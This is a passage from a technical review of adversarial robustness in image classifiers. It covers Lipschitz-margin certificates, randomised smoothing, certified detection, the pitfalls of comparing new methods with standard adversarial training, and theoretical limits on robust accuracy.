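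Training also made the certificate much tighter. For the ordinary network, DeepFool's distances were about 80 times the certified radii, mainly because the computed value of L was 40 times the steepest slope the researchers found. After Lipschitz-margin training, L was only 1.4 times the steepest slope, and the median ratio between DeepFool's distance and the certified radius was 1.72.

The certificate was weaker on a larger network, a 16-layer wide residual network for photographs of house numbers, where the median certified radius was only 0.029. Under an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 55.11%, compared with 20.98% for a network trained with weight decay, while clean accuracy fell from 98.31% to 96.38%. The certificate therefore did not prove most of the robustness measured under attack.

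### Maximising the certified radius

Certified-radius maximisation (CRM), which Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes. If L_yj limits the slope of the difference between logits y and j, the radius is:

$$\underline r(x)=\min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_\theta^{\,y}(x)-f_\theta^{\,j}(x)}{L_{yj}}$$

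This gives 0.4 for the linear classifier no matter how the score is divided between the logits. For correctly classified images, the training loss adds a penalty to the cross-entropy. The penalty shrinks as a smooth version of this radius grows. CRM has the same aim as DyART, but it replaces the search for the nearest boundary point with a formula that gives a guaranteed lower bound on the distance to it.

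CRM also computes tighter Lipschitz bounds. A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so its output is half its input plus a remainder whose slope is at most one half in size. CRM merges the linear half with the weight matrices on either side before measuring how far they stretch a vector. In the two-layer example above, the merged matrices leave every vector unchanged, so the bound is ½·1 + ½·4 = 2.5 instead of 4. On CIFAR-10, combining these tighter bounds with pairwise constants cut the average divisor from 23.43 to 11.26, which roughly doubles the certified radius for a given logit margin.

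Fazlyab and colleagues report accuracy without an attack, under PGD and with a certificate, all for the same networks. The CIFAR-10 results below use an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or 0.14, and the same small architecture. GloRo is an earlier method based on the product of layer constants:

| Training method | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| GloRo | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
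| CRM | 74.82 | 72.31 | 64.16 |

CRM's certified accuracy was 5.8 points higher than GloRo's, but its clean accuracy was 2.2 points lower. On Tiny-ImageNet, CRM certified 17.98% of images, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method, although the paper calls the results on par. The comparison has no standard adversarial training baseline, so it does not show which approach gives more robustness under attack.

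### Enlarging linear regions

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) obtains a lower bound on the margin without a Lipschitz constant. It uses the region around an input where no ReLU switches on or off, so the network is linear there. If the nearest point on the linear boundary is closer than the region's edge, the distance to that point is the exact margin. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is a lower bound, because the label cannot change before the input leaves the region.

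Suppose the linear formula puts the decision boundary at a distance of 0.4, but a unit switches on or off at 0.1, so the certificate is only 0.1. If training moves the switch to 0.5 and leaves the linear formula unchanged, the certificate becomes 0.4 and is exact. The method therefore adds a penalty for images that lie close to the edge of their region or to the decision boundary. Larger regions also help exact solvers, because fewer patterns of active units occur near each image. The paper reports its clearest gains when an exact solver checks the networks.

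### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of one

More recent methods choose layers so that the product of their constants is a fairly tight bound on the constant of the whole network. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so a stack of orthogonal layers has a constant of exactly 1. Adding activation functions that never increase distances keeps the constant at or below 1. The certified radius is then the logit margin divided by √2, which takes a single forward pass to compute, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on a decade of such networks.

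An ordinary gradient step would destroy the weight matrices' orthogonality. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation at every update. It approximates the rotation with a few matrix multiplications and removes the accumulated error once per epoch.

Convolutions are a further obstacle. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves lengths only if it shifts the image, with or without reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. This design let them train networks with up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million.

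### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight ℓ2 guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. *Position* (2025) gives it in the form:

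$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula is another Lipschitz certificate. Smoothing limits how quickly the probabilities can change, so σΦ⁻¹(p) for any class changes by at most the distance the input moves. A perturbation of length r therefore lowers the top class's value by at most r and raises the runner-up's by at most r, so the two cannot meet until r reaches half the original gap. This bound is exact for a flat boundary. If the input is 0.4 from the boundary, noise with σ = 0.5 leaves 78.8% of copies on the correct side, and the formula gives a radius of exactly 0.4.

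The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. It is also probabilistic, because it relies on class probabilities that we can only estimate by sampling. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, this limits the certified radius to about 1.23, however far away the boundary is.

Raising σ allows larger radii but makes the noisy images harder to classify, so accuracy at small radii falls. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each image and proves that the certificate still holds if σ stays constant throughout the certified region. One smoothed network selects σ and another classifies the image. Each certifies a radius within which its output stays constant, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy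 at radii from 0.5 to 1 was 15.6% to 20.0% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier input-dependent methods. Inference required about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

### Training the smoothed radius

Training on noisy images makes the original network more accurate under noise, but it does not target the radius. *MACER* (2020) adds the radius to the loss. For correctly classified images, the loss has the form:

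$$-\log\hat p_y(x)+\lambda\max\{0,\ r_0-\hat r(x)\}$$

Here p̂ is the network's average class probability over several noisy copies of an image, r̂ is the radius computed from these averages, and r₀ is the target radius. Averaging probabilities instead of counting labels makes the radius differentiable. Misclassified images contribute only the first term.

The second term has the same form as the margin loss in MMA training, but uses a probabilistic lower bound instead of a distance found by an attack. The target also keeps the updates stable by acting as a ceiling. Without it, images with very large radii could dominate the gradient, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as a probability approaches 1.

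On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, *MACER* reports approximate certified accuracy of 57% at a radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues had reported 49% at that radius a year earlier. MACER trains faster than an earlier method that attacks the smoothed classifier during training, because it needs no attacks. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) estimates that MACER can increase the average certified radius by 10–20% over ordinary smoothing, but that it increases training computation more than tenfold.

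### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Hu and colleagues report the following certified accuracies for LipNeXt. The CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters and used synthetic training images. The ImageNet networks have two billion parameters, and the researchers trained a separate one for each radius:

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7 | 81.7 |
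| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

These are the highest figures in the paper's comparisons with other Lipschitz networks. Without synthetic images, LipNeXt's best result on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 is 73.2%. LipNeXt's lead on ImageNet at that radius is small, since an earlier network with 86 million parameters reached 40.7% using synthetic images.

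Smoothing can certify larger radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) claims the best CIFAR-10 results to that date at radii of 0.75 and 1, using a diffusion model to remove noise before classification. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5. These figures need caution because the paper also reports 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.25. Under the standard formula, that radius is eight standard deviations, and confirming it with 99.9% confidence would take about 10¹⁶ noisy copies, so the result must come from a different certificate or contain an error.

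For comparison, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 described earlier has 90.83% clean accuracy and 69.24% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8% at a budget of 0.42 and cannot be higher at 0.5, so it is at least 13 points below the ResNet-50's accuracy under attack. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is slightly higher than the ResNet-50's, which suggests that the Lipschitz constraint need not reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the network is large and is trained on extra data.

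The results described so far don't allow such a direct comparison on ImageNet, because the attack tests used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, that budget allows an ℓ2 change of up to 6.1, far larger than the certified radii. Clean accuracy still gives an upper limit, so the LipNeXt network's true robust accuracy at a radius of 1 lies between its certified accuracy of 22.4% and its clean accuracy of 41.0%.

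A gap between one network's certified accuracy and another's accuracy under attack can have several causes. The certificate may be too loose, the constraints may have made the network less robust or less accurate, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples. Comparing the two measures on the same network removes the effect of the constraints. At 36/255, the CRM network misclassifies about 25% of the images without an attack and another 2.5% under PGD, while the certificate covers 64.2%. The remaining 8.2% are undecided. A stronger attack could find adversarial examples for some of them, and a tighter bound could certify others.

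Loose bounds clearly matter for ordinary networks. The ordinarily trained network in the same comparison withstood PGD on 32.5% of images but was certified on none. Constraints seem to matter more on ImageNet, where LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 57.0%. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 in the LLR experiments had 69.2%, despite training against a much larger perturbation budget.

### Certified detection

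A Lipschitz bound can also identify inputs that might be adversarial. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, published in October 2026. Suppose an attack moves an image from class A to class B. The difference between the two logits must change by at least the original logit margin plus the new one, and it can change by at most √2·L‖δ‖. If q denotes the gap between the two highest logits, then:

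$$q(x+\delta)\le\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|-q(x)$$

An adversarial example within a budget of ε therefore has a logit gap of at most √2·Lε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, a detector that rejects every input with a gap of 0.42 or less catches every successful attack within that budget. The guarantee requires a valid Lipschitz bound for the whole network, and it covers only ℓ2 perturbations up to ε. The detector will also reject some unaltered images.

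On a CIFAR-10 network with a known Lipschitz constant, the detector rejected 10.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5. The paper compares this with rejecting any input whose certified radius is below ε, which gave 59.0% false alarms at ε = 0.3 on the same kind of network. But by the paper's own formula, the two rules are the same, so the detector's lower false-alarm rate probably comes from computing the radii differently, not from the new inequality.

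For ordinary pretrained networks, Zhang and colleagues replace L with a local estimate based on the input and a slightly perturbed copy. One version also uses a nearby point with a larger logit margin. On a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1, this version rejected all the successful attacks in the main test and 29.9% of clean images. The researchers count 75.0% of the successful attacks as formally certified, meaning the local estimate was high enough for the proof to apply.

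This is a much weaker guarantee than the one with a known L. A defender cannot check whether the estimate is high enough, because that requires the original image, which the defender does not have. The certified share also depends on the attack. Against an attack designed to maximise the wrong class's logit margin, the detector still rejected every successful example, but the certified share fell to 8.5%. Estimating L from several perturbed copies raised that share to 77.5%.

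Larger margins make detection more practical because fewer clean images fall below the threshold. At ε = 0.5, the detector rejected 93.6% of clean images on the ordinarily trained network. After ℓ2 adversarial training, it rejected 32.2% and still caught 99.6% of successful PGD attacks.

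## Testing whether a method beats standard adversarial training

Most of the methods described so far have no certificate, so the evidence for them is robust accuracy under attack. They often beat standard adversarial training by only one or two percentage points, and changing ordinary training settings can shift robust accuracy by more than that. A fair comparison changes only the training method and gives both methods an equal chance to do well.

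### A procedure for a fair comparison

Each step below has at least one common error. "Too high" means the error makes the new method's gain look larger than it is.

| Step | Common error | Effect on the apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same architecture, including activation functions and normalisation layers | Giving the new method a larger network | Too high |
| Use the same training images, real and synthetic | Adding synthetic images for the new method only | Too high |
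| Use the same schedule, batch size, weight decay and weight averaging | Copying the baseline's result from an older paper with too little weight decay | Too high |
| Stop both methods by the same rule, using held-out images | Testing the baseline at its last epoch and the new method at its best | Too high |
| Tune both methods with equal effort | Trying many settings for the new method and one for the baseline | Too high |
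| | Training the new method with settings tuned for the baseline | Too low |
| Train several networks per method from different random seeds | Reporting the new method's best run | Too high |
| Run AutoAttack and an attack adapted to the method | Testing only with PGD | Too high if the method weakens PGD |
| Test at several perturbation budgets | Reporting only the budget that suits the new method | Too high |
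| Report clean accuracy | Ignoring a fall in clean accuracy | Too high |
| Report training time | Ignoring the extra computation | Too high |

Nearly all of these errors favour the new method, because the people who run the comparison usually designed that method. Weight averaging, in the third step, means testing a running average of the weights from many updates instead of the final weights.

### Weight decay and other ordinary settings

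*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the training settings used in 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. Training lasted 30 to 300 epochs, with batches of 32 to 256 images. Weight decay was 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005.

Tuning the settings of standard adversarial training can improve its robustness. For a WideResNet-34-10, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 from 46.43% to 52.19%. Clean accuracy hardly changed (85.87% to 86.07%), so almost all of the gain came from a fall in boundary error, from 39.44% to 33.88%. Cross-sections of the decision boundary also showed larger margins with the higher weight decay. The change required no special loss function or extra computation.

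The researchers also retrained TRADES with two values of weight decay. The AutoAttack accuracies below are for the same architecture and budget:

| Weight decay | Standard (%) | TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72 | 50.94 |
| 0.0005 | 52.19 | 53.83 |

When TRADES and standard adversarial training use the same weight decay, TRADES leads in robust accuracy by 2.22 points at one value and 1.64 at the other, but its clean accuracy is about two points lower at both. Its lead in robust accuracy grows to 5.11 points if only TRADES uses the higher weight decay, and it falls 1.25 points behind if only standard adversarial training does.

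Other training settings also affect robust accuracy. On a ResNet-18, replacing the usual stochastic gradient descent with the Adam optimiser lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 44.04%. On the WideResNet, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD by 6.4 points, but by only 1.1 points when the learning rate rose in proportion. Mild label smoothing, which trains the network to give the true class slightly less than full probability, raised AutoAttack accuracy by up to 0.8 points. Gradually increasing the learning rate or the perturbation budget at the start of training made almost no difference.

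Pang and colleagues warn against ranking methods by their released code or networks, because a good method can look poor if its designers chose bad settings.

### Robust overfitting

The choice of epoch can matter even more than weight decay. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and tested the network throughout. Error under 10-step PGD fell to 43.2% soon after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, but robust overfitting then raised it to 51.4% by the end of training. Robust overfitting also raised final error by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 points on ImageNet at 4/255.

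Much of the apparent progress since the original adversarial training came from early stopping. TRADES had a published error of 43.4% under a 20-step attack, but its designers had stopped training early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Standard adversarial training stopped at its best epoch had an error of 42.3% under the same attack. Comparing the published TRADES result with standard adversarial training at its last epoch would therefore show a gain of about eight points that came from early stopping.

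Rice and colleagues' conclusion that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all the newer methods is too strong for TRADES. Their standard adversarial training used a weight decay of 0.0005, while the published TRADES code used 0.0002. Pang and colleagues pointed out this difference, and in their matched tests TRADES kept a lead of about two points.

Choosing the best epoch on the test images gives a method an unfair advantage, but Rice and colleagues found that the advantage can be small. When they used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop training a PreActResNet-18, its error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best epoch on the test set.

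Other remedies for overfitting, including stronger weight penalties, mixup and cutout, did not clearly improve on early stopping. Their errors at the best epoch were between 46.3% and 48.6%. The exception was adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs, with labels assigned by an ordinary classifier, which lowered the error to 40.2%.

### Attacks that change the result

Pang and colleagues' results for friendly adversarial training (FAT) show that testing with PGD alone is not enough, because it can understate how much robustness a method loses. On a ResNet-18, FAT raised clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points and lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD by less than one point, but it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.9 to 2.6 points.

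AutoAttack can also rank two networks in the wrong order. MeanSparse takes the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench and adds an operation that removes small variations in its internal features. MeanSparse's accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, compared with 73.71% for the original network, but falls to 73.10% under an adapted attack that uses a smoother substitute for the operation when computing gradients. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, a similar attack turns an apparent gain of 2.11 points into a loss of 0.42. A new boundary method also needs to be tested with an adapted attack, especially if its loss depends on a particular attack.

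### DyART's comparison on CIFAR-10

DyART, the method that follows the exact gradient of the margin, has one of the more careful comparisons in this field. Xu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with each method and tested it with AutoAttack at five budgets. They used weight averaging throughout and chose the stopping epoch on 1,024 held-out images. Subtracting accuracies splits the robust error at 8/255 into natural error and boundary error. All figures are percentages:

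| Method | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 12/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.35 | 32.45 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 17.08 | 28.64 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 |
| MART | 16.63 | 30.46 | 52.91 | 35.16 | 18.80 |
| AWP | 15.73 | 30.35 | 53.92 | 35.24 | 20.40 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 16.04 | 33.82 | 50.14 | 31.57 | 16.98 |
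| MMA | 16.78 | 39.20 | 44.02 | 26.45 | 13.78 |
| GAIRAT | 13.41 | 48.43 | 38.16 | 19.01 | 7.55 |
| DyART | 14.45 | 30.86 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 |

DyART beats standard adversarial training by 1.49 points of robust accuracy at 8/255. Boundary error falls by 1.59 points and natural error rises by only 0.10, so the gain comes from larger margins. At 16/255 the lead is 4.67 points. MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL-TRADES do worse than standard adversarial training at 8/255. GAIRAT has the lowest natural error and by far the highest boundary error, which fits the earlier finding that its weights mainly made PGD less effective.

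The comparison with TRADES is less favourable for DyART. DyART leads by 0.41 points in robust accuracy at 8/255, but only because its natural error is 2.63 points lower, which outweighs a boundary error 2.22 points higher. TRADES leads by 0.91 points at 12/255 and 0.80 points at 16/255.

#### Is a gap of 0.41 points real?

With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 54%, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46/10,000), or about 0.5 percentage points. If the two networks had been tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points. DyART's lead over standard adversarial training is about two of these standard errors, but its lead over TRADES is less than one.

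Both networks faced the same images, so a paired test can detect smaller differences than an unpaired one. It uses only the images on which exactly one network withstands the attack. A lead of 0.41 points means that DyART withstands the attack on 41 more of these images than the other network does. The standard error of this difference is about the square root of the number of images on which the networks disagree. With 1,000 disagreements, the standard error is about 32, and the lead is only 1.3 standard errors. The lead would be significant at the usual 5% level only with fewer than about 440 disagreements. The published totals do not include the number of disagreements.

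Variation between training runs is a separate source of error. In their table, Xu and colleagues report a spread of 0.14 points for DyART and 0.19 for TRADES at 8/255. These figures suggest that retraining would not usually reverse the order, but every run uses the same test set, so they cannot show whether the lead would hold on new images.

#### Unequal tuning

Xu and colleagues report results for 12 settings of DyART on this network and one setting for each baseline. If the 12 settings were equally good and each result varied by 0.2 points through chance, the best would look about 0.3 points better than it was. Picking the best setting does not seem to explain DyART's main result, because two other settings scored slightly higher at 8/255.

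The extra settings show that the ranking at large budgets depends on tuning. With a margin threshold of 20/255 instead of 16/255, α = 5 and the same λ, DyART beats TRADES in clean accuracy and at all five budgets. Its clean accuracy is 83.94%, and its robust accuracy is 54.39% at 8/255 and 23.61% at 16/255. Raising the threshold to 32/255 and halving λ increases robust accuracy at 16/255 to 26.30% but lowers clean accuracy to 81.52%. TRADES had no similar search, so a different coefficient or a larger training budget might also have improved its results at 12/255 and 16/255.

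Setting α = 0 tests DyART's main idea, which is to prioritise small margins, because the cost function then weights every margin below the threshold equally. With α = 0, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.78%, against 54.69% with the published α = 3. Clean accuracy was 0.45 points lower, and robust accuracy at 16/255 was 0.76 points higher. Prioritising small margins therefore changed the balance between clean accuracy and robust accuracy at the larger budget, but it did not produce DyART's lead at 8/255.

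#### Checking the baselines

The DyART paper's baselines come from its own runs, so outside results are a useful check. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports a TRADES model with the same architecture, trained without extra images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.37%, close to the 54.28% of the TRADES baseline in the DyART paper, but its clean accuracy was 84.55%, 1.63 points higher than the baseline's. Label smoothing and a slightly lower TRADES coefficient may explain the difference. Against this model, DyART's lead is 0.32 points in robust accuracy and 1.00 in clean accuracy.

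The baseline for adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) looks weaker. Xu and colleagues obtained 53.92% robust accuracy with AWP, while Wang and colleagues list a published AWP network with 56.17% robust accuracy and 85.36% clean accuracy, also without extra data. The two robust accuracy figures are not strictly comparable because the published network, a WideResNet-34-10, is slightly deeper. But the 2.25-point gap is larger than DyART's lead over any of the strong baselines, so a better-tuned AWP might well have come first.

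The normalisation layers also affect the size of DyART's lead. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with group normalisation instead of batch normalisation, and 100 epochs instead of 200. Standard training fell from 53.20% to 46.27% and DyART from 54.69% to 50.03%, so DyART's lead more than doubled, from 1.49 to 3.76 points. DyART led TRADES by 0.74 points in the repeated comparison.

DyART also takes longer to train. On a ResNet-18, one update took 1,171 milliseconds with the 20 search steps used in the experiments, compared with 531 for standard adversarial training and 573 for TRADES. Running standard training for longer would not necessarily make up the difference. Wang and colleagues found that, without extra images, training TRADES for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered its best AutoAttack accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

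### The comparison with synthetic images

Xu and colleagues also trained DyART with 10 million additional images from a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into images step by step. Wang and colleagues had used the same kind of images with TRADES, so the two results allow a comparison on one architecture:

| Method | Synthetic images | Epochs | Batch size | Clean (%) | Robust, 8/255 (%) |
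|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 10 million | 400 | 512 | 91.25 | 64.19 |
| TRADES | 20 million | 1,200 | 2,048 | 92.43 | 66.31 |
| DyART | 10 million | 1,200 | 1,024 | 93.69 | 63.89 |

With 10 million images, TRADES has 0.30 points more robust accuracy than DyART and 2.44 points less clean accuracy, but DyART trained for three times as many epochs. The second row is the closer match in training length. It uses 20 million images, but in tests at 400 epochs, going from 10 to 20 million raised robust accuracy by only 0.08 points. At 1,200 epochs, TRADES has 2.42 points more robust accuracy than DyART and 1.26 points less clean accuracy.

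Lowering the TRADES coefficient could probably close the gap in clean accuracy. When Wang and colleagues lowered it from 5 to 2 with one million synthetic images, clean accuracy rose by 1.34 points and robust accuracy fell by 1.03. If accuracy changed by the same amounts in the longer training run, TRADES would reach about 93.8% clean accuracy, slightly above DyART, and 65.3% robust accuracy, 1.4 points above DyART.

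This estimate combines results from different settings, and DyART may have been at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues did not tune it for the new data, though they expected further tuning to help, and they used a lower initial learning rate than Wang and colleagues. Still, the results give no sign that DyART's small lead over TRADES persists when both methods have plenty of data.

The synthetic images also reduced DyART's natural error from 14.45% to 6.31%, but its boundary error only from 30.86% to 29.80%. With TRADES, 10 million images lowered natural error by 6.70 points and boundary error by 3.12.

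### What raised the scores on RobustBench

In a July 2026 analysis, Bunzel counted 98 robust networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. The networks were published between 2018 and 2024, so the ranking gives little information about the newest training methods. The top network is a WideResNet-94-16. On CIFAR-100, the leader is a WideResNet-70-16 from Wang and colleagues, which was trained with 50 million synthetic images and reaches 42.67% robust accuracy.

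The experiments of Wang and colleagues show how much data, training length and size can add while the loss stays the same. Every row below except the last uses TRADES, and the last is RobustBench's top entry:

| Network | Synthetic images | Epochs | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Boundary error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | None | 400 | 84.55 | 54.37 | 30.18 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12 | 63.35 | 27.77 |
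| WideResNet-28-10 | 50 million | 400 | 91.24 | 64.53 | 26.71 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 50 million | 1,600 | 92.27 | 67.17 | 25.10 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 | 22.56 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | Not listed | 93.68 | 73.71 | 19.97 |

The first million synthetic images add 8.98 of the 19.34 points between the first and last rows. Another 49 million images add only 1.18 points at the same training length. Training for longer, with larger batches, adds 2.64. The larger WideResNet-70-16, which also trained for somewhat longer, adds 3.52, and the remaining 3.02 points separate it from the top entry. The split depends on the order of the steps because, for example, more data might help a large network more. But the first four gains total 16.32 points without any change of loss, while DyART gains 1.49 over standard training.

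TRADES is itself a boundary method, because its second term comes from a bound on boundary error. Under matched conditions it beats standard adversarial training by about two points, and this gain may be part of the scores of today's best models. Most of the difference between those scores and that of the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues must still come from other sources.

Synthetic images help partly by preventing robust overfitting. Without them, the AutoAttack accuracy of Wang and colleagues' network fell by 9.08 points between its best and last epochs. With 200,000 synthetic images it fell by 0.80 points, and with 500,000 it did not fall. The synthetic images did not make epochs longer, because each epoch still used 50,000 images, 70% to 80% of them synthetic. However, training the generator and producing the images took extra computation.

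The quality of the images matters as well as their number. A million images gave 57.78% robust accuracy when the diffusion model used five steps to produce each one, and 63.35% when it used 20 steps, which made the images statistically much closer to real ones.

RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data, so researchers cannot use its "extra data" label to identify a fair baseline. They also need to know what data the generator was trained on. On Tiny-ImageNet, Wang and colleagues reached 23.40% robust accuracy with a generator trained only on that dataset, and 31.30% with one trained on the full ImageNet collection, which contains far more photographs. A margin method that used the ImageNet generator would therefore look almost eight points better than a baseline that used the Tiny-ImageNet generator, even if the method's loss contributed nothing.

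*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) later used these generators in another way, by training a classifier so that its internal features match those of a diffusion model. It reports consistent improvements in adversarial training across several datasets.

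## How large a margin the data and the task allow

Even with more data, larger networks and longer training, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack. Better training might remove these failures, or something in the data or the task itself might keep every possible boundary too close to some inputs. Researchers have argued for several such limits, starting from very different assumptions.

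### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a two-class task that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. The label y is 1 or −1. The first feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is ηy plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because η is small, each of these features on its own carries almost no information about the label.

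With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that predicts the label from the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 2η, which moves the average to around −0.03y and makes this classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the first feature withstands any attack with a budget below 1, but its clean accuracy is 95%.

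Tsipras and colleagues prove that no other classifier avoids the conflict. If its clean error is δ, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and a clean error of 1%, the argument is as follows:

1. The attacker takes an input whose first feature is correct and shifts its weak features. The result looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose first feature is wrong.
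2. Unaltered inputs with a wrong first feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 1% error can misclassify at most a fifth of them.
3. It therefore gives the right answer for at most a fifth of the attacked inputs in step 1. Those inputs make up 95% of the data, so robust accuracy is at most 19%. Distributing the 1% of errors in any other way gives a lower figure.

At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%. The theorem holds even with unlimited data, so better training cannot exceed the limit. It shows that tasks with such a limit can exist, but not that classifying photographs is one of them. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when they had few training images, and reduced it when they used the whole dataset. This would happen if adversarial training stopped networks from using weak but useful features,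 though other explanations are possible.

### How far apart the classes are

If two images with different labels were less than 2ε apart, no boundary could stay at least ε from both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens in four image datasets. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label, and did the same from each test image to the training set. The smallest distances were:

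| Dataset | Budget ε | Training to training | Test to training | Half the training distance, as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

These figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest training distance is 0.106, or about 27/255.

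Yang and colleagues then prove that a robust and accurate classifier exists if the classes are separated. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a member moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the boundary is at least r from every member. They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

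The measurements do not rule out the conflict, though, because the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from that task with d = 10,000 noisy features. Any two examples differ a lot in at least one feature, so even the closest pair from opposite classes is almost certain to be more than 4 apart in ℓ∞ distance, over 60 times the budget of 0.06. The class distributions overlap, but a sample of this size does not show it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern the images in the datasets and do not imply perfect robustness on the whole distribution.

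The nearest-member classifier also needs every member of each class. If it has only the training images, it can mislabel a new image, because that image can be far from every training image of the other classes and even farther from those of its own.

Training experiments from 2020 suggest that the difficulty lies in generalising to new images. After standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network withstood 10-step PGD on 93.5% of training images but only 43.5% of test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES raised the test figure from 48.58% to 52.32% and barely changed clean accuracy. Dropout did not improve robust accuracy for standard adversarial training. A second attack, which aims at several wrong classes, led to similar conclusions. The large gaps between training and test accuracy suggest robust overfitting, so early stopping might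 have given some of the same gain.

### Room for a simple boundary

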